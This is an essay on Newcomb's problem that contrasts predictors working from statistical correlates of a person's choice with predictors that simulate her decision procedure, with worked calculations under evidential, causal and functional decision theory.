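# Predicting an agent's choice from correlates versus from its decision procedure

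## Newcomb's problem and why the predictor's method matters

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor with a very good track record forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box. The contents can't change by the time she chooses. She knows all of this except what the prediction was.

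The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into print in 1969. The payoffs fit in a small table:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's track record. Whatever the agent does, the predictor has very probably foreseen it. So if she takes one box, she will very probably find $1 million in it, and if she takes both, she will very probably get only $1,000.

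The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the money is already in place. If the opaque box contains the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent is $1,000 better off with both in either case, so decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reinforces the argument with an example in which a friend of the agent helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is inside, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the agent richer. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent can therefore follow the advice without looking at the signal, and whether the friend exists hardly seems to matter.

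Martin Gardner described the puzzle in *Scientific American* in 1973, and so many readers wrote in that he asked Nozick to go through the letters. Nozick's reply filled most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. The other 22 proposed some form of cheating or thought the set-up was impossible. Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

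### Two theories of choice, and a third

Most of the philosophical debate has been between two general theories, each of which backs one of the arguments.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges an act by the outcome she should expect given that she does it. She multiplies the value of doing the act in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state *conditional on the act*, then adds up the results. It makes no difference whether the act helps cause a good state or is only a sign of it. In effect, she asks how pleased she would be to learn that she was going to do the act.

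Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. The agent multiplies the same values by different probabilities, namely how likely each state would be if she did the act. If the act has no influence on the state, this is simply how likely she thinks the state is anyway. CDT ignores any evidence her choice provides about things it doesn't influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between auspicious and efficacious acts.

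EDT and CDT usually agree. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she shouldn't study. Both theories reject this reasoning, because studying raises the chance of passing and is also evidence of passing. They disagree only when an act is evidence of something it doesn't influence, as in Newcomb's problem.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both causal and evidential decision theory. Under FDT, the agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision function wherever anything computes or represents that function. Her own act is one such place, and an accurate model of her held by the predictor would be another.

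### The arithmetic

Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, and assume it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Assume also that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the standard EDT calculation:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

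With R = 0.9, one-boxing has an expected value of 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. Setting the two expected values equal gives 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, so an agent who follows EDT takes one box whenever R is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the transparent box holds so little compared with the big prize. If the big prize were only ten times the small one, R would have to exceed 0.55.

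Nozick presumed in his original paper that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. At that accuracy, the expected payoffs under EDT are 600,000 for taking one box and 401,000 for taking both. Neal thinks many people would still take one box, which is plausible given how many philosophers argue for one-boxing with predictors well short of perfect. Low accuracy matters here because a predictor needs no extraordinary powers to achieve it.

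For CDT the relevant number is the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. Call it q.

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly 1,000 more whatever q is, and R doesn't appear in the calculation. Some theorists hold that one-boxing becomes clearly rational once the prediction is certain to be right, since the choice is then between a million dollars and a thousand. Defenders of CDT reject one-boxing even then, because an agent who one-boxes in front of a perfect predictor gets her million but would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

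The obvious objection to CDT is that its followers end up poorer. Causal decision theorists mostly concede this but deny that it counts against the theory. Schwarz's textbook notes that business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but that doesn't make buying a business-class ticket a way to get rich. On this view, the successful one-boxers did well because the predictor gave them a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers had to choose between nothing and $1,000. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes it as standard lore in the field that irrationality is sometimes rewarded. Causal decision theorists can also accept that a person who sees the problem coming should cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor examines her, while holding that one-boxing is still a mistake when she makes the choice.

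### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem is the standard reason for doubting that the one-boxers' wealth settles Newcomb's problem in their favor. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but the two are correlated because a lesion in some people's arteries causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, cancer. An agent who would enjoy smoking, and who can't tell whether she has the lesion, is deciding whether to smoke.

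Schwarz's textbook gives numbers for this case. Smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer is worth −10, so the outcomes are worth 1 (she smokes and stays healthy), 0 (she abstains and stays healthy), −9 (she smokes and gets cancer) and −10 (she abstains and gets cancer). Suppose the probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. The EDT value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and the value of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. So under EDT, applied in this simple way, she should abstain. But abstaining does nothing for her health, and whether or not she has the lesion, she is better off by 1 if she smokes. Under CDT she should smoke, and most people who consider the case think that is right.

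Nozick had used a similar example in his reply to Gardner's readers. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes a fatal disease and also a tendency towards scholarly life. The son would prefer to be an academic, but he takes up professional baseball because an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice is evidence about which man is his father, but it has no effect on which man it is. Nozick asked why correlation should be a good enough reason to leave $1,000 behind if it isn't a good enough reason to play baseball.

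Yudkowsky and Soares make smoking worth $1,000 and not dying of cancer worth $1,000,000, which gives the smoking lesion problem the same payoff table as Newcomb's problem. They still think the cases differ, and they argue for this in terms a causal decision theorist can follow. Before the predictor makes its forecast, a CDT agent would gladly commit to one-boxing if she could, because the commitment raises her chance of finding $1,000,000. She would turn down a commitment never to smoke, because it wouldn't change whether she has the lesion. The argument shows that two problems with the same payoffs and similar correlations can differ in what produces the correlation. It doesn't prove that she should one-box after the predictor has left, since CDT can accept the whole argument and still two-box.

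Defenders of EDT also have a reply, based on screening off. A fact C screens off A from B when learning A doesn't change the probability of B for someone who already knows C, that is, when P(B given A and C) = P(B given C). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with a barometer. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Once someone knows the air pressure, the barometer reading gives no further evidence about the storm. If the pressure drops but the barometer sticks, a storm is just as likely as if the barometer had worked.

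Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, and the agent can notice whether she has it. The craving is evidence of the lesion, but smoking is no further evidence, because the craving screens off the act from the lesion. Her probability of cancer is then the same whether or not she smokes, so EDT tells her to smoke. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence", where the tickle is the craving. It works only to the extent that the lesion operates through something the agent can detect in herself. It may prove too much, since Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of EDT built on it also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

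### A track record without a method

Most versions of Newcomb's problem give the predictor's accuracy but are vague about its method. In Gardner's column, Nozick invites readers to imagine the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of their brains, or as God if they prefer. In Schwarz's textbook, the predictor is a demon with a brain scanner. Other versions mention only a run of past successes. The predictor enters the EDT calculation above only as the number R, and the CDT calculation only through q.

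Predictors can achieve the same R by very different methods. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that the predictor knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English. Another predictor might instead run a copy of the agent through the same choice and fill the box according to what the copy does. Suppose the copying is imperfect, and both predictors have been right 90% of the time over many trials. Anyone who knows only these track records will calculate the same expected payoffs for both predictors, 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing.

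The agent usually knows more than that. If she is Scottish, she knows it, and so she knows everything the first predictor knew about her. Her nationality is related to her choice roughly as air pressure is to the barometer, so choosing one box gives her no further reason to think that the million is there. The 90% figure describes a mixed population of Scots and English and may not apply to her. One of Gardner's correspondents, the economist William Bamberger, made a similar complaint about one-boxers in general. He wrote that they compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should compare the payoffs open to a given individual.

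With the copy, she has nothing similar to look up. The predictor's information is about how her reasoning comes out, and she won't have that herself until she has finished reasoning. If she thinks of a new argument halfway through and changes her mind, a good copy will have thought of it too. The two predictors also differ if she binds herself in advance. A firm resolution to one-box, made before the predictor starts work, would change what the copy does, but it would not change whether she is English or Scottish, which is what the other predictor relies on.

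Whether the predictor's method should affect her choice is disputed. On a straightforward reading of CDT it should not, because she cannot influence the contents of the box in either case. Under FDT it matters a great deal, because only the copy shares her decision function. MacAskill counts this against FDT because, in his view, the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation or using some other method. But the method can also matter to a defender of CDT. Neal, who thinks CDT gives the right answer in every version of the problem, takes both boxes when the predictor sorts people into categories and only one when it simulates their thoughts.

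## Predicting from traits that go with the choice

Someone could build a predictor today that sorts people into categories. Neal describes a design that needs only ordinary measurements, plenty of money and "flexible ethical principles". The design answers a common objection from philosophers, that Newcomb's problem is unreal. Arif Ahmed, whose book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) is a leading defence of EDT, called the problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face.

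### Sorting people into categories

The predictor starts with traits it can check before the choice. Neal's examples are North American birth, no philosophy courses, height under 180 cm and brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four yes-or-no traits sort participants into 16 categories. A trait can help predict the choice without helping to produce it. A philosophy course might well change how someone reasons about the boxes. Height presumably doesn't, but shorter people are more often women, and women may one-box at a different rate from men. The method works as long as one-boxing is more common in some categories than in others, which it very likely is, since many other habits vary in this way.

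For each category i, the predictor measures the share of the population in it (wᵢ) and the fraction of its members who take one box (qᵢ). It then chooses pᵢ, the probability of forecasting one-boxing for a member of that category.

The shares are easy to estimate by sampling. The one-boxing rates are harder, because people may not do in front of a real box what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. So the predictor has to stage fake Newcomb problems. It tells a sample of people that its accuracy is some R, perhaps bribes others to vouch for this, and watches what the sample does. If the observed rates don't allow an accuracy of R, it tries again on new people with a smaller R. Once it can achieve the accuracy it advertises, it can run the real game honestly. Neal concedes that the predictor might never achieve an advertised R above 0.5005, the level at which EDT starts to favour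 one box, but he thinks this unlikely.

The accuracy among one-boxers (R₁) and among two-boxers (R₂) is then:

R₁ = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

R₂ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

In the first formula, the denominator is the fraction of the population who take one box, and the numerator is the fraction who take one box as the predictor expected. The second formula does the same for two-boxers.

Neal works through a case with two categories. One holds 80% of people, of whom 5% take one box. The other holds 20% of people, of whom 55% take one box. For every 1,000 people, that gives:

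| | Large category | Small category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Two-boxers | 760 | 90 | 850 |
| People | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The obvious rule is to forecast whatever most people in the category do. That gets 110 of the 150 one-boxers right (0.733) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (0.894). But the standard problem gives the predictor the same accuracy for both groups, and to achieve that it has to randomize. Suppose it still forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small category, and forecasts one-boxing for people in the large category with probability p. Equal accuracy requires

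(40p + 110) / 150 = 760(1 − p) / 850

which gives p = 0.139 and an accuracy of 0.770 on both sides. No other policy does better with these categories while treating the two groups equally.

Making the predictor equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers lowers its overall accuracy. The majority rule is right about 870 people in 1,000, and the randomized rule about only 770. Forecasting two-boxing for everyone would be right about 850. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first saw no puzzle in a 90% accurate predictor, because he assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes and the predictor could forecast that every time. Such a predictor is accurate overall but gives nobody a reason to one-box, even under EDT, because its forecast is the same whatever people do. With an accuracy of 0.770 for both choices, the simple EDT calculation gives 770,000 for taking one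 box and 231,000 for taking both.

### What the agent may know

So far R has been a frequency that an outside observer could record. The agent has to decide using her own probabilities, and she knows a great deal about herself. Neal therefore adds a condition that other writers often leave implicit. Let C be the event that the prediction is correct, A₁ and A₂ the acts of taking one box and both boxes, and B everything the agent knows that might matter. Then

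Pr(C | A₁ & B) = Pr(C | A₂ & B) = R

B can include where she lives, whether she has a headache, which way she is leaning and which arguments she has just remembered. Given either choice, none of this must change how likely she thinks it is that the predictor predicted her choice correctly. If this condition fails, the EDT calculation with R is correct for the observer but may be wrong for her.

The condition is easy to break by accident. In a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, plays the game with a philosophy graduate student. Cassandra asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. The student's classmates jeer when another contestant takes one box. She takes both and leaves with $1,000. The story seems meant to make fun of two-boxers, but taking one box would have left her with nothing. As Neal points out, she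 could work out before choosing that the opaque box was empty. She knew what Cassandra knew, and she could hear what philosophy students thought.

If an agent knows her category and the predictor's p for it, her probability that the million is in the box is p, whether she takes one box or two. Her category screens off her choice from the prediction, just as nationality does when the predictor relies on whether people are Scottish or English. In the example above, an agent who knows she is in the large category has a 0.139 chance of the million either way. Under EDT, one box is worth 139,000 to her and both are worth 140,000, so she should take both. An agent who knows she is in the small category is certain of the million and should also take both.

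The same numbers explain why one-boxers look so successful. Average winnings in the example are roughly as follows:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Large category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Within each category, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers still do far better overall, because 73% of them belong to the small category, where the box is always full, while 89% of two-boxers belong to the large one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It is a good reason to doubt the "if you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" argument against two-boxers when the predictor works this way.

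Suppose the agent knows all the shares, rates and probabilities but does not know which category she is in. Before choosing, she gives herself a 0.2 chance of being in the small category. If she takes one box, that rises to 110/150, or 0.733, because most one-boxers are in it. Her probability of finding the million is then 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770. If she takes both, her chance of being in the small category falls to 90/850, or 0.106, and her probability of finding the million is 0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230. The predictor is right with probability 0.770 in either case, so the condition holds again. This works for any number of categories, because her calculation uses the same sums that define R₁ and R₂. Almost everyone knows their own height and age, but many would not know their brain volume or which variant of some gene they carry.

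In intermediate cases, the agent knows her category but not how often people in it one-box, so her own choice is some evidence of what people like her do. Neal models this with a predictor whose R is 0.7 and an agent who initially thinks every one-boxing rate is equally likely. If two categories are the same size, her probability that the predictor is right is exactly 0.7. If they hold 80% and 20% of people, it is 0.717 for someone in the larger and 0.631 for someone in the smaller. With firmer prior opinions about what each group does, these probabilities can differ much more. In the most lopsided case he tabulates, a member of the smaller category should put the predictor's chance of being right at 0.769 if she takes one box and only 0.287 if she takes both.

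EDT can still favour one-boxing despite these departures. It does so whenever the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, or equivalently, whenever the average of the two accuracies exceeds 0.5005. (David Lewis made this point about the prisoner's dilemma.) In the lopsided case the average is still 0.528, so an agent who follows EDT takes one box. When she knows both her category and the predictor's rule, the two accuracies are p and 1 − p, which always average 0.5, so EDT no longer gives her a reason to one-box.

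Private knowledge is the most serious threat to the condition. An agent might have grown up with fringe religious beliefs that she thinks shaped her reasoning, or she might come up with an unusual argument for two-boxing while she deliberates. A predictor that knows only her category would know about neither. High accuracy helps a little, since it is easier to think of oneself as one of the exceptional 10% than as one of the exceptional 0.01%. The predictor can also keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that "unusual" traits are common within them. Neal accepts that nobody can be sure a real set-up would satisfy the condition. He thinks it is enough that people can easily imagine one that would, which seems right for a question about what it would be rational to do.

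### Shafir and Tversky's experiment

Psychologists have tried something that looks like a category predictor on real people. Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) is mostly about how people reason when they don't know an opponent's move in a game. After several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, the experimenters gave 40 participants one last problem. They said that a new MIT program had analysed each participant's earlier answers and used them to predict the final choice. One box held 20 points, and the other might hold 250. Participants read that 92% of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both.

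Of the 40 participants, 65% took one box and 35% took both. There was no program, but Neal recounts that the experimenters checked afterwards whether a simple rule applied to the earlier answers could have predicted the choices. They found one that would have been right for 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers, which is well above what EDT needs. But they picked the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on anyone new. The result makes a real category predictor plausible but doesn't show that one would work.

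Neal has several other reservations about the experiment. The claimed accuracy was 92% for one-boxers and 83% for two-boxers, which he considers a minor flaw. About a dollar was at stake, so participants may have cared about something other than the money and had little reason to question the program's record. The session took around 40 minutes, which left little time to think about the last question. Nobody asked participants whether they believed the advertised accuracy applied to them personally, so there is no way to tell whether they met his condition on what they knew.

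Ahmed argues that the participants probably didn't face Newcomb's problem. He suspects they thought the program had detected whatever was causing their initial inclinations. If so, EDT would also have told them to take both boxes, because they could notice those inclinations themselves. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this in particular. Schwarz argues in the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that they arguably did face the problem, since a person only has to believe that someone has predicted her choice, whether or not anyone has.

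Shafir and Tversky explained the one-boxing as "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence what has already happened, without believing that it can. More recent experiments suggest that the wording of the problem matters a lot. In the first study reported in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 84.8% of 99 people one-boxed, while in the second, 66.3% of 92 people two-boxed. The second study added a sentence saying that the predicting machine collects its information beforehand, and recruited people through a different website. It also asked comprehension questions about all four possible outcomes, where the first had asked only about the two in which the machine is right. The researchers suspect that the extra questions made the biggest difference, because they drew attention to the fact that one's choice can't change whether the money is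 there. But the second study made all these changes at once, so their effects can't be separated. Both studies also excluded around 70% of the people recruited, mostly for failing checks or misunderstanding the problem. I would put little weight on any single percentage from this literature as a guide to what people naturally think.

### The tickle defence

Ahmed's remark about initial inclinations applies the tickle defence. In the smoking lesion problem, the defence was that an agent who notices her craving already has the bad news about her health, so smoking is rational for her under EDT.

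The same argument applies to a predictor. Suppose the predictor bases its forecast on a trait that inclines people towards taking one box, and the agent notices this inclination in herself. Her inclination is evidence that the opaque box is full. If nothing else connects her choice to the forecast, taking both boxes doesn't weaken that evidence, so under EDT she should take both.

Gallow's review of a collection of essays, *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, describes a similar but broader claim by José Luis Bermúdez. Bermúdez argues that in realistic cases an agent can obtain all the readily available information about the prediction before she chooses. She then learns nothing new about it from her act, so EDT and CDT agree. Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defence, used it to defend EDT, whereas Bermúdez uses a similar idea to deny that such cases are Newcomb problems.

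The defence assumes that the lesion works through desire and that the agent knows what she desires. Philosophers have questioned both assumptions. Bas van Fraassen suggested a lesion that affects whether an intention to smoke results in smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's real options are then trying to smoke and not trying, and that trying is not evidence of the lesion. Schwarz finds that reply convincing but is more worried about self-knowledge. EDT requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value given her beliefs and desires. It doesn't require her to know what they are, and according to many psychological theories, people often don't.

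Ahmed suggests that deliberation would reveal the desire anyway, because the agent becomes confident that she will smoke as she comes to a decision. Schwarz answers that while she is only fairly confident, learning that she will smoke would still be bad news. By the time she is certain, she has already made up her mind, and it is too late for the theory to guide her choice.

Neal raises a different difficulty, which matters more for Newcomb's problem. A lesion could work through the way people make decisions. He imagines a world in which everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Interviews find no difference between smokers and abstainers in what they want or believe. The lesion must then be making people more likely to use a decision rule, such as CDT, under which they should smoke. No craving reveals the lesion beforehand, and an agent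 learns which rule she follows by seeing what she decides. EDT now seems to imply that she should abstain, but Neal thinks she should smoke, just as in the ordinary case.

Both Eells and Ahmed considered this possibility and rejected it. Eells argued that if the agent is rational, the lesion can't affect which rule she uses. But that requires everyone involved to have settled on the correct decision theory, and as Neal observes, the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can get this wrong for decades. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion must work through something other than the decision rule. This is a good point about realistic lesions, but it doesn't apply in a world where everybody knows about the correlation.

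Newcomb's problem resembles this second kind of world. The problem fixes what participants want and what they believe about the set-up, so people who choose differently must be reasoning differently. A category predictor uses traits, such as height or education, that correlate with different ways of reasoning. It can therefore predict people's choices well without modeling how they reason.

Ahmed himself makes nearly the same point when he discusses the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players deliberate in the same way, and neither can foresee the result. A player might know her beliefs, her desires and even her inclination halfway through, and still not know what she will decide. Her final decision would then be new evidence about what the other player does. This seems to me a good answer to the tickle defence in general, but it doesn't help an agent who knows her category and the predictor's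 rule. The forecast came from her category, so she can already work out what it was, even if she doesn't know how her deliberation will end.

### Acting as one would after learning the cause

An agent who doesn't know her category could still ask what she would do if she found out. Pollock's *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010) argues that thinking about how the predictor works supports a form of CDT. In the version Neal describes, the predictor uses a gene with two variants, one that goes with one-boxing and one with two-boxing. A genetic test would show the agent which variant she has, and so whether the opaque box is full. Pollock treats it as uncontroversial that she should take both boxes after either result. He concludes that she should also take both without the test, and that paying $500 for the test would be a waste of money.

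In the general form of the argument, as Schwarz describes it, the agent knows in advance that she would rationally prefer both boxes if she had certain information about the opaque box. Ahmed replies that she faces two different problems, because her choice is a sign of what is in the box before the test but not afterwards. A choice can therefore be rational in one situation and irrational in the other. Assuming that she must choose the same way in both means assuming that only causal connections matter, which EDT denies.

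I think Ahmed is right that the argument begs the question, but his position has an odd consequence. Suppose half the population has each variant and the predictor is 90% accurate. Pollock calculates that the informed agent, who takes both boxes, receives $501,000 on average. According to EDT, an agent who takes one box without looking can expect $900,000. So if agreeing to the test is no evidence about her genes, according to EDT she should refuse it even when it is free, turning down accurate information about the box because she knows she would act sensibly on it.

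Neal raises a related objection using the lesion that affects people's decision rules. He thinks EDT would recommend that an agent pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion, and then smoke whatever the result. This looks like a waste of money, but whether EDT recommends it depends on what paying is evidence of. If people without the lesion are the ones who pay, then paying is as good a sign as abstaining that she lacks the lesion, and it leaves her free to smoke. If paying isn't evidence that she lacks the lesion, EDT would recommend skipping the test and abstaining. Neither policy is attractive, though a committed evidentialist could accept either.

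The underlying disagreement is about the dominance principle, which says that an agent should choose an act that is better in every possible state of the world. Weirich (2015), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of Ahmed's book, explains that Ahmed accepts this principle only when the agent's acts are not evidence about the states. Defenders of CDT accept it whenever the agent's acts don't cause the states. Each side can therefore accuse the other of assuming its conclusion, and I doubt that another thought experiment about a gene will settle the disagreement.

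Neal tries to make progress with what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. Here the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone. It finds out what proportion of, say, adult Torontonians would take one box, and it fills every opaque box if this is more than half and leaves every box empty if it is less. Participants know that the proportion is either R or 1 − R, but not which. An agent who thinks these equally likely, and who considers herself typical, can treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, her probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

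0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

With R at 0.8, she should be 80% confident of finding the million if she takes one box, and 80% confident of finding nothing in the opaque box if she takes both. Under EDT, she should therefore take one box. But every Torontonian's opaque box has the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves $1,000 richer than every one-boxer.

An evidentialist can still compare cities. If the predictor ran the game in many cities, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%, one-boxers would win $800,000 on average and two-boxers $201,000. But this comparison has the same structure as the one between the large and small categories, and it is hard to see why an agent in Toronto should care about it, since leaving $1,000 behind won't move her to a city with better boxes.

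If two-boxing is clearly right here, we need to explain why so many people disagree. Neal attributes the disagreement to the number of possible causes. In the smoking lesion problem there are only two cases to picture, and the agent should obviously smoke in both. He contrasts this with a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, which church they attend and whether they have read *Peer Gynt* or *The Divine Comedy*. The predictor has some mixture of church lists, library records and bowling scores, and is right 80% of the time. No participant could say which of these traits links her choice to the forecast, or in which direction. Neal thinks that if she knew all the details, she would clearly see that she should take both boxes, and that she is tempted into quasi-magical thinking because she doesn't know them. That may well be true of people who one-box on instinct,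 but it doesn't explain why Ahmed, who fully understands the causal story, takes one box.

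## Predicting by running a copy of the agent

A predictor could build a copy of the agent, put it in front of two boxes and see what it does, without using statistics about other people. David Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), called this kind of simulation the predictive process "par excellence". In his example, the predictor finds out whether Lewis will take his thousand dollars by giving a replica of him the same offer.

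For Lewis, a replica could be anything from an atom-for-atom duplicate to a small working model, such as a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, as long as its workings correspond systematically to the agent's. A replica that predicts the agent's choice only slightly better than chance is enough to make EDT and CDT disagree. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, and Lewis used this to argue that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem in which each prisoner is a rough simulation of the other. In his version, two separated prisoners may each take $1,000 or decline it, and each receives $1,000,000 only if the other declines.

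Lewis, a causal decision theorist, would take the thousand no matter how closely the replica resembled him. Neal finds it strange that philosophers could describe such a replica without noticing that a person who knows about it may be unable to tell whether she is the original or the replica.

### An agent who may be the simulation

Neal's version needs technology that nobody has. While the participant waits in an examination room, the predictor measures her brain and body in great detail. It then simulates her upcoming deliberation on a powerful computer, faster than real time, and fills the opaque box only if the simulated participant takes only that box. The simulation has to include the deliberation room, since even a broken pencil lead might change her train of thought.

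Suppose the participant knows all this. The simulated participant knows it too, sees two boxes and believes she is a real person. A deliberating agent therefore can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is real, her choice determines how much money she gets. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty, with the cause preceding the effect as usual. Provided that she wants the real participant to be rich in either case, both possibilities are relevant to her choice under CDT.

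These are the payoffs to the real participant:

| | One box | Both boxes | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is real; the simulation took one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| She is real; the simulation took both | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| She is the simulation; the real agent will take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| She is the simulation; the real agent will take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

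Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is worse in the last two rows. Neal gives each identity a probability of one half, so the advantage of one-boxing under CDT is

½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500

Under EDT the advantage is 999,000 × R, which is nearly twice the CDT figure when R is close to 1. The figures differ because under CDT she counts only the effects of the one choice she is making, while under EDT she also takes into account that the other participant will probably choose as she does.

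R doesn't appear in the CDT figure because Neal assumes every error comes from the real and simulated participants choosing differently. If errors come instead from a careless assistant who fills the wrong box with probability e, the simulated choice changes the chance of the million by only 1 − 2e. With e = 0.25, the advantage falls to 249,500.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe another predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. The probability she should assign to being the simulation depends on a dispute about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines how many times someone wakes up with the same memories. It is 1/4 if she should still give heads and tails equal odds, and 1/3 if tails should count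 double because that world contains two of her. One-boxing is better by 249,250 in the first case and by about 332,667 in the second, so she doesn't have to settle the dispute before choosing.

In the basic case, any probability above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation is enough to favor one-boxing. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about a version in which the agent can see into both boxes.

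Several people found the argument independently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published it on his blog in November 2005 as *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and a blogger known as Count Iblis followed a month later. Neal (2006) gave a short version in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* and mentioned that he had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. More recently, a mathematics student proposed it again as *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*.

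### What the simulation has to be like

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything with the right functional organization has a mind, whatever it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation is conscious. Someone who rejects functionalism may think the simulation is a "zombie" that behaves like her but experiences nothing. She knows she is conscious, so she knows she is the real participant. Neal thinks she should then treat the predictor like one that uses categories, and take both boxes.

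He doesn't argue for this, and it has an awkward result. The zombie goes through the same steps, arrives at the same statement that it is conscious, and takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty. A causal decision theorist can still give the usual argument for two-boxing, but that will persuade only people who already accept it.

Cooper and colleagues tentatively suggest a way to avoid the question of consciousness. If an agent believes that something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself, whatever goes on inside it. This changes the argument considerably, because she may no longer be uncertain about whether she is a simulation. If she knows that the prediction is a line in a ledger, she knows that she isn't that line, so she needs some other reason to choose as if she might be.

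The simulated agent also has to care about the real participant's money, since her own existence will presumably end soon after she chooses. If she wouldn't care about the real participant were she the simulation, she should choose as though she were real, which under CDT means taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts nearly match the real participant's, and he doubts that it is even coherent. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cares only about "me" in this narrow sense has no reason to care about her own future.

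That seems too quick. Her future self will remember this moment, whereas the real participant will never remember anything the simulation went through, so an egoist has a principled reason to care about her future self but not about the real participant. The argument is safer if the agent's goal doesn't refer to herself. In his 2006 paper, Neal suggests that she may have meant to give the money to charity all along. Aaronson, replying to a commenter, stipulates that she wants to maximize the earnings of the "you" in the real world.

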